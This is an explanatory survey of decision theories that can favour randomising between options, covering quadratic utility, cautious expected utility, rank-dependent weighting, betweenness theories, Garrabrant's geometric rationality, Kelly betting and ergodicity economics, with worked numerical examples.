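Suppose an agent scores each option by multiplying its expected utilities under two functions, u and v. Getting $40 for sure scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a 40% chance of $100 scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the agent likes the two equally. A fair coin flip between them gives a 20% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40 and a 30% chance of nothing. This mixture scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the agent strictly prefers it to both options. The agent still respects dominance, because u and v both rise with money.

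The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose lottery A has expected utilities a and a′, lottery B has b and b′, and both products equal k. The even mixture scores

¼(a + b)(a′ + b′) = ¼(2k + ab′ + ba′).

The numbers ab′ and ba′ are positive and their product is k², so their sum is at least 2k. The mixture therefore scores at least k, and it scores more than k unless A and B have the same pair of expected utilities. Geometric averaging, covered in the next section, also uses products of this kind.

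In this theory, an agent can dislike risk and still prefer mixing. If v(40) is 0.5 instead of 0.2, both functions are concave, and Chew and colleagues show that such an agent dislikes any increase in risk that leaves the average payout unchanged. Then $40 for sure scores 0.4, the same as a 63.2% chance of $100, but an even mixture of the two scores about 0.406.

### Mixture symmetry

Mixture symmetry replaces independence here. It requires that, if A and B are equally good, every mixture that gives A less than half of the probability is as good as some mixture that gives A more than half. Chew and colleagues prove that, given continuity and respect for dominance, this axiom makes αA + (1 − α)B exactly as good as (1 − α)A + αB for every α. In the example with v(40) = 0.2, a mixture with a 1/4 chance of the sure $40 and a 3/4 chance of the gamble scores 0.175, as does the mixture with those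 probabilities swapped.

Independence implies this axiom, but someone who rejects independence may still find it attractive. For example, an agent might get A or B depending on whether a ball drawn from an urn is red or blue. The agent may think that facing the urn is different from simply having A, but it could still be indifferent about which colour goes with which lottery.

The axiom doesn't settle whether mixing is good or bad. If A and B both score k, the quadratic formula gives their mixture a score of

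k + 2α(1 − α)(c − k),

where c is the average value of φ when one draw comes from A and the other from B. In the example k is 0.16 and c is 0.2. Mixing helps when c exceeds k and hurts when it falls short, and either way the effect is largest at even odds. The square of one expected utility plus a second expected utility is also quadratic, for instance, and it never favours mixing.

The same agent can prefer mixing among some lotteries and dislike it among others. Chew and colleagues show that, in the triangle of lotteries over three outcomes, mixture symmetry allows up to three regions. The agent prefers mixing among the better lotteries, is indifferent to it in the middle, where indifference curves are straight, and dislikes it among the worse ones, though any of these regions may be empty. With four or more outcomes, the pattern can be much more complicated, and for some quadratic formulas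 no region has a uniform attitude to mixing.

### A society that prefers the coin

In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) answer Harsanyi with the quadratic model of society mentioned earlier, which they base on mixture symmetry. They keep his assumptions about individuals and about unanimity but do not require society's ranking to satisfy independence. Instead, it satisfies continuity, mixture symmetry and randomisation preference. Under this last axiom, if society is indifferent between two lotteries, and one person strictly prefers the first while another strictly prefers the second, then society strictly prefers an even mixture of the two lotteries to either one.

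They prove that a society meets these conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, one that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. An example that treats everyone alike is

W = λ Σᵢ uᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢuⱼ,

where uᵢ is person i's expected utility and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, W is the square of the total, which gives the same ranking as Harsanyi's sum. For any smaller λ, society favours the coin. In Diamond's case with λ = ½, giving the kidney to either patient outright scores 0.5. A fair toss gives each patient an expected utility of ½ and scores 0.75.

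Epstein and Segal also rewrite W as the square of average expected utility minus a penalty for the variance in expected utility across people. The penalty therefore applies to unequal prospects, and the toss makes the prospects equal.

This is the exception to the rule about the mild form. Society ranks the toss above both of the allocations it might produce, so it violates dominance, judged by its own ranking of outcomes. The theory can allow this because it assumes unanimity, whereas Chew, Epstein and Segal assumed dominance. The toss doesn't violate unanimity, because each patient is better off with one of the two allocations than with the toss.

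Epstein and Segal point out that extending mixture symmetry from two lotteries to three would rule out a preference for mixing. The extended axiom says that if three lotteries are equally good, swapping the probabilities of any two while leaving the third alone makes no difference to how good the mixture is. Suppose the third lottery is identical to the second. Swapping the probabilities of the first two then changes the total chance of getting the first, so the axiom would make every mixture of the two distinct lotteries equally good. Epstein and Segal defend limiting the axiom to two lotteries on the grounds that a third breaks the symmetry that made the original axiom appealing. Their defence is convincing in this example, because one of the two distinct lotteries appears twice and the other only once.

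A harder problem is that the zero point of each patient's utility function is arbitrary, but moving it changes the value of W and can change society's ranking unless we also rewrite the formula. To give W a fixed meaning, Epstein and Segal assume we can meaningfully say that one person is twice as well off as another. Harsanyi's sum requires only that we can compare gains and losses between people.

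### Cautious expected utility

The cautious traveller who scored each plan by the lower of two expected utilities faced a similar problem, since multiplying one function by ten could reverse the ranking. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, avoid it by comparing sums of money instead of utilities. Their agent has a set of utility functions, all of which rise with money. For each function, the agent works out the certainty equivalent of the lottery, the sure sum that the function ranks level with it. The lottery's value is the smallest of these sums:

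V(p) = min over v of v⁻¹(E_p[v]).

Multiplying a function by ten leaves its certainty equivalents where they were.

The theory's main axiom is negative certainty independence. If a lottery is at least as good as a sure sum, and we mix each with the same third lottery in the same proportions, the mixture containing the first lottery must be at least as good as the one containing the sure sum. Full independence would also require a sure sum that is preferred to a lottery to stay preferred after such mixing. The axiom doesn't require this, because mixing removes the sum's certainty, and a cautious agent may have preferred the sum for its certainty.

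This attraction to sure things is called the certainty effect. Starmer gives an example that also goes back to Allais. Many people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so the switch violates independence.

Two utility functions are enough to produce both the switch and a preference for mixing. Let their values be as follows, with straight lines in between.

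| | $0 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Second function | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |

These give the following certainty equivalents, to the nearest dollar.

| Lottery | First function | Second function | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $2,667 | $3,500 | $2,667 |
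| 25% chance of $3,000 | $750 | $375 | $375 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $667 | $500 | $500 |
| 60% chance of $4,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Five-in-six chance of $3,000 | $2,500 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Even mixture of the last two | $2,250 | $2,500 | $2,250 |

The first four rows show the certainty effect. The last three show an agent who is indifferent between two gambles but would pay up to $250 more for a coin toss between them than for either one. A different function gives each gamble its lowest valuation. Under each function, the mixture averages a low valuation of one gamble with a higher valuation of the other, so the mixture's lowest valuation is higher than that of either gamble.

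Both patterns require functions that value risky lotteries differently and an agent that adopts the more pessimistic valuation. The functions all value a sure sum the same, which is why certainty is attractive. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) reports that when the set of functions is finite, such an agent strictly prefers to randomise in at least one choice if and only if it violates expected utility theory in the direction of the certainty effect.

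However, a cautious agent never gains by mixing a sure sum with an equally good lottery. At least one of the agent's utility functions ranks the two equally, and it ranks every mixture of them equally too, so the cautious value of a mixture can't exceed the sure sum. The agent with the product formula did gain from mixing a sure $40 with a gamble. That agent violates negative certainty independence, because when each of the two options is mixed half-and-half with the gamble, the mixture containing the sure $40 scores higher, 0.18 to 0.16. Both theories rank a mixture at least as high as the worse of the options mixed, but they disagree about which mixtures are improvements.

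### Weighting probabilities by rank

An older idea is that people distort probabilities. In the simplest version, the agent replaces each probability p with a weight f(p) and adds up the weighted utilities. Suppose f(p) = √p and two prizes each have a utility of 1. A fair toss between them scores √0.5 + √0.5, about 1.41, so the agent prefers the toss to either prize. It would still prefer the toss to either original prize if the toss were between slightly worse prizes, which violates dominance. Starmer gives the opposite case, in which the weights add up to less than one and the agent takes a sure sum over a gamble whose every outcome is at least as good. Any departure from f(p) = p leads to some violation of dominance, and most theorists have treated that as sufficient reason to reject the theory.

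John Quiggin's rank-dependent theory of 1982 solves the problem by applying f to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. With the outcomes in order from worst to best,

V = u(x₁) + f(chance of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + f(chance of xₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the worst outcome, which it counts in full because it is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each successive improvement, weighted by f(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and f rises from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1.

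Comonotonic independence replaces independence. If two lotteries share an outcome with the same probability, replacing it with another outcome in both doesn't affect the preference between them, provided that the ranking of outcomes within each lottery stays the same. The axiom doesn't apply to Allais's original choices, because changing the shared 89% chance of $1 million to an 89% chance of nothing moves that outcome from the middle of the riskier lottery's ranking to the bottom.

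The shape of f determines the attitude to mixing. In a half-and-half mixture, the chance of doing at least as well as any given outcome is the average of the chances in the two lotteries. If f is concave, it gives this average chance at least the average of the weights it gives the two original chances. This holds for every outcome, so the mixture scores at least the average of the two lotteries' scores. If f is convex, the mixture scores at most that average.

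Take three outcomes with utilities 0, 0.6 and 1. A lottery then scores

0.6 × f(chance of the middle outcome or better) + 0.4 × f(chance of the best).

With f(p) = √p, getting the middle outcome for sure scores 0.6, and so does a 36% chance of the best outcome. An even mixture of the two gives a 68% chance of the middle outcome or better, including an 18% chance of the best, and scores about 0.664, more than either option alone. With f(p) = p², a 77.5% chance of the best outcome matches the middle outcome for sure. An even mixture of these options scores only about 0.532, so this agent would pay to avoid the coin flip.

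Economists often call the two shapes optimism and pessimism. Given an even chance of a better or a worse outcome, the square-root agent puts a weight of 0.71 on the better one, while the squaring agent puts 0.25 on it. In rank-dependent theory, an agent that dislikes every increase in risk must have a convex f, and a convex f never favours mixing. Chew, Epstein and Segal count this inflexibility against the theory, since a quadratic agent can dislike risk and still favour mixing.

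Many economists prefer a probability weighting function shaped like an inverted S, concave at low probabilities and convex at high ones. An agent with this function favours some mixtures and dislikes others, as in Blavatskyy and Feri's example of the two prizes.

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak defends a version of the rank-dependent formula, called risk-weighted expected utility, as a theory of rational choice. It uses the agent's own degrees of belief in place of given probabilities, and the function f represents the agent's own attitude to risk, meaning how much the agent cares about good possibilities compared with guaranteeing a decent minimum. Buchak argues that a rational agent may care about such features of a gamble as a whole. Risk-averse agents in this theory typically have a convex function, such as f(p) = p².

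Rejecting independence therefore does not by itself make Buchak's theory support a preference for lotteries. Its risk-averse agent accepts fewer coin tosses than an expected utility maximiser does. The theory also allows a concave risk function, which produces a preference for mixing because the agent gives good outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant.

### Why betweenness theories never favour mixing

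Some theories accommodate the Allais choices with straight indifference curves. One is weighted utility, which Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, writes as

V(p) = Σ u(x)w(x)p(x) / Σ w(x)p(x),

with a positive weight w(x) for each outcome. The toy rule that produced the Allais choices earlier is a case of this. It gives nothing a weight of 1.1 and a utility of about 1.8, and gives $1 million and $5 million weights of 0.1 and utilities of 20 and 30. Bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, so even a 1% chance of nothing does a lot of damage to a gamble that is otherwise excellent.

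Dekel found the general form. Every level of satisfaction v, from 0 to 1, has its own utility function u(·, v), which gives the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1. The value of a lottery is the v that solves

Σ u(x, v)p(x) = v.

Expected utility theory uses the same utility function at every level of value, whereas here the function may change from level to level. But if two lotteries both have value v, each has an expected utility of v according to the function for that level. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so every mixture of the two also has an expected utility of v according to that function. The mixture therefore has value v, and the agent is indifferent between it and the original lotteries.

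Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion (1991) shows how far such an agent can depart from expected utility theory. An outcome x keeps its utility u(x) if this is no higher than the value v of the whole lottery. If u(x) is higher than v, the theory reduces it towards v, to (u(x) + βv)/(1 + β). A positive β means that the agent minds disappointment more than it enjoys a pleasant surprise.

Let β be 1 and use the outcomes with utilities 0, 0.6 and 1 again. A 75% chance of the best outcome has value 0.6, because at that level the best outcome counts as 0.8, and 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The agent is therefore indifferent between this gamble and the middle outcome for sure. Mixed half-and-half with the worst outcome, the sure outcome has value 0.2 and the gamble about 0.23, so the agent violates independence. But a half-and-half mixture of the gamble and the sure outcome has value 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.375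 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the agent is indifferent between the mixture and either option alone.

The case for betweenness theories rests partly on convenience. Weighted utility relies on a version of the independence axiom that allows the proportions of the mixtures to be adjusted. Starmer doubts that this axiom has much intuitive appeal and suspects that people adopt it because it yields a simple formula. Dekel also had in mind game theory and consistency over time, where either liking or disliking mixtures causes problems.

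The choice between quadratic and weighted utility may come down to whether to allow a strict preference for mixing. *The Projective Independence Axiom* (Chew, Epstein and Segal, 1994) gives a single axiom that, with suitable continuity and monotonicity, leaves only these two families. Of the two, only weighted utility always satisfies betweenness, which rules out a strict preference for mixing.

### Choosing at random on purpose

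An agent with a preference for mixing can make its own lottery between two options by tossing a coin. An observer who offered it the same choice many times would see it sometimes pick one option and sometimes the other.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues turn this idea, which they trace to a 1985 paper by Machina, into a general model. For every menu of lotteries, the observer knows how often the agent chooses each item. Combining these frequencies with the odds within each lottery gives a single final lottery, which the model treats as the agent's actual choice from all possible mixtures of the menu's items. The agent values randomising only for the final odds it produces.

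Their axiom, Rational Mixing, gives a condition for such behaviour to make sense. Suppose an agent could also have produced its final lottery from menu 2 by mixing options in menu 1. Then its pick from menu 1 should be at least as good as anything it could have produced from menu 2. The observer can't see the agent's preferences, so the axiom requires only that no mixture available from menu 2 stochastically dominates the pick from menu 1. The same requirement applies to the first and last menus in any chain linked in this way.

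An agent satisfies Rational Mixing if and only if it behaves as though it had a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that respects dominance, and always chose the best available mixture. The model neither requires nor rules out a strict preference for mixing. For example, the ranking can be rank-dependent with a convex f, in which case the agent randomises only between options it ranks equally.

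An agent that strictly prefers some mixture must violate Regularity, the condition that removing an item from a menu never makes the agent less likely to choose one of the remaining items. Regularity seems hard to object to, since there is no obvious reason why taking away the fish would make anyone less likely to order the steak.

The product formula shows why. Suppose an agent can choose $40 for sure, a 40% chance of $100, or a third lottery with a 17% chance of $100, a 57% chance of $40 and a 26% chance of nothing. Its best choice is to toss a fair coin between the first two, which scores 0.18. The third lottery scores about 0.178, and including it would lower the mixture's score. So the agent takes the sure $40 half the time. If the 40% chance of $100 is removed, the sure $40 scores only 0.16, and the best remaining choice is the third lottery, without mixing. Removing an alternative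 has cut the probability of choosing the sure $40 from a half to zero, because the sure $40 was valuable as part of a mixture with that alternative.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, if the underlying ranking is continuous, three conditions are equivalent: the agent randomises for some reason beyond indifference, some mixture is strictly better than both of its components, and Regularity fails somewhere. The failure of Regularity separates the model from its main alternative, random utility, in which the agent's tastes fluctuate and it picks whatever is best by its current tastes. An item that is best in a large menu is still best after other items are removed, so random utility always satisfies Regularity. A model by Drew Fudenberg and co-authors that rewards the agent directly for spreading its choices also always satisfies Regularity.

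A violation of Regularity doesn't by itself prove that someone prefers mixing. People sometimes choose an item more often after a clearly inferior version of it is added to the menu. Deliberate randomising can't explain this, because a dominated lottery is never part of the best mixture.

Observers seldom see choices from every possible menu. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, show how to test whether a limited record of choices is consistent with quasi-concave preferences. Under such preferences, every mixture of a set of lotteries is at least as good as the worst lottery in the set, and so is anything the agent has chosen over one of those mixtures. The agent's preferences therefore can't be quasi-concave if the record shows that it strictly prefers each lottery in the set to at least one of these mixtures or chosen alternatives. If no finite set of lotteries produces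 this contradiction, some quasi-concave ranking fits the record. The simplest failure is an agent that picks A over a mixture of A and B, and B over the same mixture, with a strict preference each time. The test can therefore detect an aversion to mixing, but an agent that passes may either like mixing or be indifferent to it.

### The theories compared

| Theory | Axioms given up | Axiom kept in place of independence | Attitude to mixing equally good options |
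|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | None | Independence itself | Always indifferent |
| Quadratic utility | Independence and betweenness | Mixture symmetry | Depends on φ; the product of two expected utilities never disfavours mixing and usually favours it |
| Quadratic social welfare | Independence, betweenness and dominance, for society only | Mixture symmetry, with randomisation preference added | Favours an even mixture whenever individuals disagree about the options |
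| Cautious expected utility | Independence and betweenness | Negative certainty independence | Never disfavours mixing; favours it for some pairs of risky lotteries |
| Rank-dependent utility | Independence and betweenness | Comonotonic independence | Favours it if f is concave, disfavours it if f is convex, and varies if f is an inverted S |
| Buchak's theory with a risk-averse agent | Independence and betweenness | A form of comonotonic independence | Never favours mixing; disfavours it for many pairs |
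| Weighted utility, disappointment aversion and other betweenness theories | Independence | Betweenness | Always indifferent |
| Deliberately stochastic choice | Independence, betweenness and Regularity, if the agent strictly favours any mixture | Rational Mixing | Any; the agent randomises when its underlying ranking favours it |

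## What is geometric rationality, and why does it favour lotteries?

Scott Garrabrant (2022), a mathematician who studies theories of rational agency, has proposed an alternative to expected utility theory that multiplies expected utilities together, as the simplest quadratic theory does. Garrabrant uses "geometric rationality" broadly, for a cluster of techniques that maximise a geometric average of some quantity. The term also has a narrow definition, which gives a rule for ranking lotteries, and this rule favours mixing.

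Under the rule, an agent holds several utility functions, each with values between 0 and 1, and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. To score a lottery L, it first works out the ordinary expected utility of L under each function. It then takes the geometric average of the results, raising each to the power of its weight and multiplying:

G(L) = E_L[u₁]^w₁ × E_L[u₂]^w₂ × … × E_L[uₙ]^wₙ.

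The functions might belong to different people, or to one person with several kinds of preference. An agent with only one function is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. With two equally weighted functions, G is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities, so it ranks lotteries as the product does. With more functions or unequal weights, the theory is not generally quadratic.

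For a given sum, the geometric average of two numbers is lower when they are more unequal. The geometric average of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5, but that of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3, and if either number is zero, the average is zero. When two options do well on different utility functions, a lottery between them evens out the expected utilities before the agent multiplies them, so the lottery can score higher than either option.

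### The married couple

Garrabrant illustrates the rule with a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob might also get a job in California, which he would like best. Suppose Alice and Bob count equally and value the three places as follows.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
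| Bob | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

If California is unavailable, the couple ranks Boston above Atlanta. But an even lottery over the two gives Alice an expected utility of 0.7 and Bob 0.4. The product is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the couple strictly prefers the lottery to either city. The best lottery gives Atlanta a 5/12 chance and scores slightly higher, at about 0.282.

Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of the job, and they must decide where to go if he doesn't get it. With Atlanta as the fallback, the product is

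(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1) × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.52 × 0.84 ≈ 0.437.

With Boston as the fallback, the product is 0.40 × 0.92 = 0.368. The couple therefore chooses Atlanta, although they would have chosen Boston over Atlanta if California had not been a possibility. Both plans include the same 80% chance of California, so this violates independence. Bob already expects to do well from California, so a given gain for Alice now raises the product by more than the same gain for Bob. With these numbers, Atlanta is the better fallback whenever the chance of California is above 1/12.

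Garrabrant thinks the couple is being fair, and that fairness can depend on what happens in other possible worlds. If the job falls through, somebody could offer to sell them a move to Boston, but he thinks they would refuse and keep to their plan.

### Bargaining between utility functions

The rule comes from John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. Each party has a fallback, the utility it would get if the talks failed. Nash's solution is the option or lottery that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Geometric rationality sets every fallback to zero and ranks all lotteries by this product.

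An advantage of this approach is that the utility functions don't need a common scale. Multiplying Bob's function by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking stays the same. The same change could alter the cautious traveller's ranking, which depends on the lower of two expected utilities.

Garrabrant also argues that the product reconciles utilitarians, who maximise the sum of utilities, with egalitarians, who maximise the lowest. As long as everyone can get something, the utility functions can be scaled so that the option with the highest product is best by both standards. In the choice between Atlanta and Boston, the best lottery gives Alice 0.65 and Bob about 0.433. If we divide each partner's function by that partner's figure, the lottery gives both of them exactly 1. On the new scale, the sum is 2 for either city and for every lottery over them, so a utilitarian is indifferent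 between them. Any other lottery gives one partner less than 1, so an egalitarian prefers this one.

This reconciliation doesn't by itself support a strict preference for the lottery. If the couple adopted the rescaled functions permanently and maximised their sum, they would be indifferent between the lottery and the two cities. They prefer the lottery only because they recompute the product for every comparison.

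Abram Demski's 2025 essay *Geometric UDT* uses the product without that consequence. Demski imagines an AI system that must commit to a plan before it learns whether humans value puppies or rainbows, which it thinks equally likely. Rainbows are easier to maximise, and humans care about whichever they value as much in the world that might have been as in the actual one. Making rainbows regardless has an expected utility of 100, while making whatever humans turn out to value has 95. An expected utility maximiser would therefore ignore puppies even after learning that humans love them. Demski instead maximises the product of the gains under the two hypotheses, measured against a fallback plan of acting on what the system learns. No other plan is better under one hypothesis without being worse under the other, so the chosen plan maximises expected utility for some probabilities, though not necessarily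 the system's own. Demski describes this proposal, unlike geometric rationality, as consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

### Where is zero?

Geometric rationality avoids the problem of scale, but it makes the zero point of each utility function matter. Suppose we set Alice's zero at the places she likes least, so that she values Atlanta at 1 and Boston and California at 0. This doesn't change her preferences among lotteries, but the couple's score is now 0.2 for Atlanta and 0 for Boston and California, which moves Atlanta from last place to first.

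Lowering the zeros can remove the preference for mixing. Adding 4 to each of the six original values and then dividing by 5 keeps them between 0 and 1. Atlanta now scores 0.84, Boston about 0.81 and the even lottery about 0.83, and no lottery over the two cities beats Atlanta. When all the values are high and close together, maximising the product is much like maximising the sum.

If the zeros are set too high, an option can have a negative value for both partners. The product of those values is positive, so the option might win even though neither partner wants it. Nash excludes options that are worse than the fallback for anyone. Garrabrant's definition rules out negative values by requiring all values to lie between 0 and 1, but it doesn't specify which outcome should be assigned zero.

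In a real negotiation, the outcome if talks fail provides a natural zero. It is much less clear what the fallback would be for two utility functions held by one person. Garrabrant suggests looking for some achievable default world, but concedes that the theory doesn't explain where the zeros come from. Utilitarians need weights and scales for the functions, egalitarians need zeros and scales, and a geometrically rational agent needs weights and zeros. Geometric rationality therefore seems more to replace the utilitarian's need for scales with a need for zeros than to solve the problem of comparing utilities.

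The agent also has to decide how finely to divide its interests into functions. Suppose each function values a different thing, and the agent can have only one of them. The best lottery then gives each thing a probability equal to its function's weight, so an agent with ten equally weighted interests pursues each with a 10% chance. This resembles Thompson sampling, a method of exploring unfamiliar options by choosing each with the probability that it is best. Randomising this way makes less sense for an agent with nothing left to learn. Garrabrant warns that agents who divide their interests too finely may never really maximise anything.

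### The cost in dominance, and attempts to explain the couple away

The couple has the strong form of the preference for mixing. They rank Boston above Atlanta but prefer an even chance of either to Boston for sure, so they choose a lottery that is stochastically dominated according to their own ranking. They would even choose a 7% chance of a disaster that both value at zero and a 93% chance of the even lottery over Boston for sure.

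This is easier to defend for a couple than for one person. Alice doesn't agree that Atlanta is worse than Boston, and the couple's ranking is only a compromise between her view and Bob's. The rule also respects unanimity, since a lottery that is better for both partners has a higher product. Garrabrant extends the argument to individuals, whose different kinds of preferences might also deserve fair treatment. But if one person has concluded, all things considered, that Boston is better, it's hard to see how a half chance of Atlanta could be an improvement. Lotteries over money are less awkward. If all of an agent's functions rise with money, as in the example with the sure $40, the agent has only the mild form of the preference and respects dominance.

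Some readers of Garrabrant's essays deny that the couple has preferences. One calls the rule a procedure for collective decisions and cites Harsanyi's theorem, which allows only a weighted sum of individual utilities. Garrabrant asks why Bob can have preferences if the couple cannot. The same reader suggests insurance, in which Bob promises to compensate Alice if the job falls through and they move to Boston. Garrabrant agrees that a couple who could transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum and arrange a side payment, but the example assumes that no efficient payment is possible when the choice is where to spend one's life.

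In another case from the discussion, two AI systems are considering a merger. One wants paperclips and the other staples, and each is satisfied only if it gets at least 60% of the universe. A merged system that maximised a weighted sum would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might agree to a coin toss, but another reader pointed out that they could toss the coin first and then build a system with only the winner's goal. That system would have no preference for lotteries.

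A different commenter would save independence by letting the couple's utility function depend on whether Bob gets the offer. "Atlanta after no offer" could then be worth more than "Boston after no offer", and the couple would maximise expected utility. This is Broome's redescription again. But the couple still prefers Boston to Atlanta after losing a 5% chance of California, and prefers Atlanta after losing an 80% chance, so the description of each outcome must also include the odds. This raises the same difficulty as the mother's biased coins. The job offer also doesn't explain why the couple prefers the even lottery when California isn't available. To explain that, the descriptions would have to include the coin as well.

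### Kelly betting has no preference for lotteries

Garrabrant's broad sense of geometric rationality includes Kelly betting, John Kelly's 1956 rule for choosing the size of a bet. A Kelly bettor maximises the geometric average of wealth over the possible outcomes. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets pay even money. Betting everything on heads every round gives the highest expected wealth, but almost certainly leads to ruin. Betting 20% of one's wealth every round gives the fastest long-run growth, about 2% a round.

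Kelly betting maximises the geometric average of wealth, which is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. It is therefore expected utility theory with a logarithmic utility function. As long as there is no chance of total ruin, where the logarithm is minus infinity, it satisfies independence and never ranks a lottery above all its outcomes.

*Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) proves more generally that an agent still satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if it averages over outcomes geometrically, harmonically or in any of a large family of similar ways. Such an agent ranks options as if it were maximizing the ordinary expected value of some other utility function. Taking a geometric average over people as well as over outcomes doesn't produce a preference for mixing, since the two steps amount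 to one large geometric average. StrivingForLegibility gets that preference by taking the geometric average of ordinary expected utilities.

The order of the steps matters too. For the even lottery over Atlanta and Boston, taking each partner's ordinary average over the cities and then multiplying gives 0.28. Taking geometric averages over the cities instead gives Alice about 0.63 and Bob about 0.35, and the product is about 0.22. Multiplying the partners' utilities within each city first gives 0.20 and 0.24, and their ordinary average is also 0.22. Only the first method puts the lottery above both cities.

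Holding back part of one's wealth, as a Kelly bettor does, is different from randomising between bets, though the two can look alike. In the example, the Kelly bettor bets 20% every round. Betting 40% every round would make wealth shrink slightly in the long run. Tossing a fair coin each round to choose between betting 40% and betting nothing would also make it shrink, but more slowly.

### Ergodicity economics

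Ergodicity economics, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, also starts from long-run growth. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one agent equals its average across many parallel copies of that agent. Wealth often isn't ergodic. Suppose a gambler repeatedly flips a fair coin, gaining 50% of their current wealth on heads and losing 40% on tails. Average wealth across many gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run almost every gambler loses about 5% a round.

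*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) argues that in such cases expected utility has little to do with what any individual will experience, and proposes that agents maximise the growth rate of their wealth. According to *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), Kelly brought economics close to this idea when he calculated growth rates, which he thought didn't require utility.

To apply the theory, the agent transforms wealth into a quantity whose changes are ergodic. This quantity is the logarithm of wealth if gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and wealth itself if they are fixed sums. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* points out that the growth rate is then the expected rate of change of the transformed quantity. So within either kind of process, the agent maximises the expected value of a fixed function and has no preference for mixing.

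The 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom* nevertheless presents ergodicity economics as a principled violation of independence. It argues that the choice between A and B can depend on the component C mixed with both. If C makes the whole process multiplicative, the agent uses the logarithm of wealth and may choose A, whereas if C makes it additive, the agent uses wealth itself and may choose B.

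One commenter replied that somebody who always maximised the expected logarithm of final wealth would make the same choices, with a fixed preference and a strategy that changes with the circumstances. This is not quite right when the bets are large. Suppose an agent with $1,000 is offered an even chance of gaining $600 or losing $500, and later rounds will offer the same sums. Ergodicity economics recommends the bet, because the average gain is $50, but an agent with logarithmic utility turns it down. If the sums were $6 and $5, that agent would take the bet too. The commenter also argued, more convincingly, that taking large additive bets risks ruin and so seems a poor way to maximise growth.

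The example also counts against the essay. Suppose later rounds instead offer a gain of 60% or a loss of 50%. Ergodicity economics then recommends refusing the first bet, although that bet still gives an even chance of ending the round with $1,600 or $500. The theory ranks bets together with the processes they belong to. If two processes led to the same final probabilities and the agent preferred one, the agent would violate reduction, which is different from violating independence. The essay grants that including the process in the outcomes would restore expected utility, but dismisses this as true by definition.

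Another commenter doubts that the theory can compare additive and multiplicative bets, since no single transformation makes both ergodic. The author answers by using a different transformation for each. But the scores are then in different units, dollars per round and percent per round, so the theory needs a further rule to rank $50 against 2%.

The essay also points out that a growth-maximising agent makes a plan for the whole sequence and sticks to it. A third commenter observed that expected utility maximisers do this too. Matt Ford, an economics researcher at Oxford, complains that much work in ergodicity economics wrongly treats expected utility as applying only to static problems.

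The essay has a better case when the timing of a payment is uncertain. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) shows that no utility function of wealth can then make the expected growth rate equal the growth rate over time. For example, suppose an agent repeatedly waits either one year or three, with equal chances, for $100. The short wait pays $100 a year and the long wait about $33 a year, so the average of the two rates is about $67. But over time the agent receives $200 every four years on average, or $50 a year.

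An agent that ranks such lotteries by expected payment divided by expected waiting time violates independence. It prefers $330 after three years, which is $110 a year, to $100 after one year. Mixing each half-and-half with $1,000 after one year reverses the preference, because the first mixture pays about $333 a year and the second pays $550. The agent still has no preference for mixing, because its score is a ratio of two expected values, as in weighted utility, and its preferences therefore satisfy betweenness. For example, a mixture of two options that each pay $50 a year also pays $50 a year.

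## Do ambiguity, cyclic preferences and incomplete preferences also give reasons to randomise?

The theories covered so far rank lotteries whose probabilities the agent knows, and nearly all of them assume that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that its preferences don't form cycles. Dropping these assumptions gives three further reasons to toss a coin. If the probabilities are unknown, a toss can be strictly better than every option in it. If preferences are cyclic, a lottery may be the only choice to which nothing is preferred, though it is never better than every option in it. If the agent can't compare its options, a toss merely seems harmless.

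### Hedging with a coin

An agent faces ambiguity when it does not assign a single probability to an event. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls, and the agent knows only that the chance of drawing red is between 0.25 and 0.75. It may bet on either colour, with utility 1 for winning and 0 for losing.

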